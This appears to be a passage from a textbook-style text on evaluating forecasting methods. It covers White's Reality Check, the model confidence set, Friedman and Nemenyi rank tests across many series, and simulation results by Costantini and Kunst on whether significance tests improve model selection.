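If 20 new methods are each tested against a benchmark at the 5% level, none is better than the benchmark, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Diebold points to two procedures designed for this problem, White's Reality Check (2000) and the model confidence set of Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011).

The Reality Check tests whether the best of many methods really beats a benchmark chosen in advance:

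1. Compute each method's average gain over the benchmark and note the largest.
2. Subtract each method's average from its gains, so that no method has an advantage left.
3. Draw blocks of consecutive origins at random until there is a new sample of the original length, keeping all the methods' gains at one origin together.
4. Record the largest average gain in the new sample, and repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times.

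The $p$-value is the share of the new samples in which the largest gain exceeds the one from step 1. Drawing whole blocks preserves the autocorrelation, and keeping the methods together preserves the similarity between them. Testing 20 variants of one model therefore raises the $p$-value much less than testing 20 unrelated methods. Adding methods that are much worse than the benchmark weakens the test, a flaw that Hansen addressed in 2005. A test by Romano and Wolf from the same year shows which methods beat the benchmark, not only whether the best one does.

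The model confidence set needs no benchmark. It starts with all the methods and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the procedure drops the worst method and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. At the 5% level, the final set contains the best method with a probability of about 95%. A large set means that the data are not enough to tell the methods apart, which is useful to know before choosing the one that takes the most resources. On the ten-value series, all three methods would probably remain, because even the largest gap, between the window mean and drift, has a $p$-value of about 0.35.

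### More than one series

With many series, researchers often rank the methods on each one and test the average ranks. Ranks put series of different scales on an equal footing, and one disastrous forecast can't dominate them. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks $\bar R_j$ of $K$ methods on $N$ series differ by more than chance:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{12N}{K(K+1)}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bar R_j^2 - \frac{K(K+1)^2}{4}\right)$$

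Suppose three methods have average ranks of 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3 on 50 series. The Friedman statistic is 9.0, above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. Under the Nemenyi test, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least 0.47 apart. The first method is therefore significantly better than the third, but the second does not differ significantly from either.

Both tests assume that the series are independent, but series from one business rarely are. A heatwave, for example, might favour one method in every shop. If the differentials of any two shops have a correlation of 0.2, the average over 50 shops is only about as informative as the average over five independent shops.

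A simple remedy is to average the scaled differentials over all series at each origin and apply the Diebold–Mariano test to the averages. The sample size is then the number of origins, so adding similar shops does not create false precision. Econometricians have developed more elaborate versions for panels of series. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) cites one that Akgun, Pirotte, Urga and Yang applied to forecasts by the OECD and the IMF.

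With thousands of series, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Katz's 0.4% gain on the M4 series had a $t$ statistic of 9, so it was almost certainly real, but few users would notice it.

### Choosing by significance or by lowest error

Someone choosing a method can take the one with the lowest error, or keep the simpler one unless the other is significantly better. On the ten-value series, the first rule leads to drift and the second to the naive forecast. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, simulated series to see which rule gives better forecasts. They used each rule to choose between a simpler and a more complex linear model based on tests on the second half of the data, usually with an expanding window, and then forecast the next value with the chosen model.

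In the first experiment, the simpler model was nested in the more complex one. Choosing the model with the lowest error selected the complex model about as often as a significance test at the 20% level would. With 50 observations, requiring significance at the 5% level before choosing the complex model improved the forecasts when the simpler model was true or nearly true, provided that the critical values came from simulation. With 100 observations, this advantage mostly disappeared. The Giacomini–White test and the Diebold–Mariano test with normal critical values were too conservative, and often led to keeping the simpler model when it was clearly worse.

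Other experiments imitated real economic series. The table shows the mean squared error of the next forecast in two of them, one based on US output growth and the other on UK inflation.

| Rule | Output, 100 values | Output, 200 values | Inflation, 100 values | Inflation, 200 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error | 1.113 | 1.041 | 0.183 | 0.191 |
| Diebold–Mariano at 5% | 1.112 | 1.038 | 0.181 | 0.183 |
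| Giacomini–White at 5% | 1.114 | 1.040 | 0.175 | 0.183 |
| AIC | 1.131 | 1.041 | 0.177 | 0.190 |
| Always the simpler model | 1.115 | 1.037 | 0.174 | 0.183 |

The output errors are in units of 0.0001. The rules hardly differ on output. On inflation, the tests did better than choosing the model with the lowest error because they nearly always kept the simpler model, which was the better one, although the paper's conclusion is that the Diebold–Mariano step was harmful there. In another experiment, where both models were wrong in most cases, the tests with standard critical values did somewhat better than choosing the model with the lowest error when there were 100 observations, and the difference was smaller with 200.

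Costantini and Kunst conclude that adding a significance test does not systematically improve forecasts. Their results suggest that such a test mainly favors the simpler method, which helps when the simpler method is the better one. This is often the case when the series is short and the other method is complex. With hundreds of test forecasts and two methods that cost the same to run, the forecaster can choose the one with the lower error. A 5% threshold makes more sense when switching methods is expensive, or when a researcher wants to present a new method as an advance.
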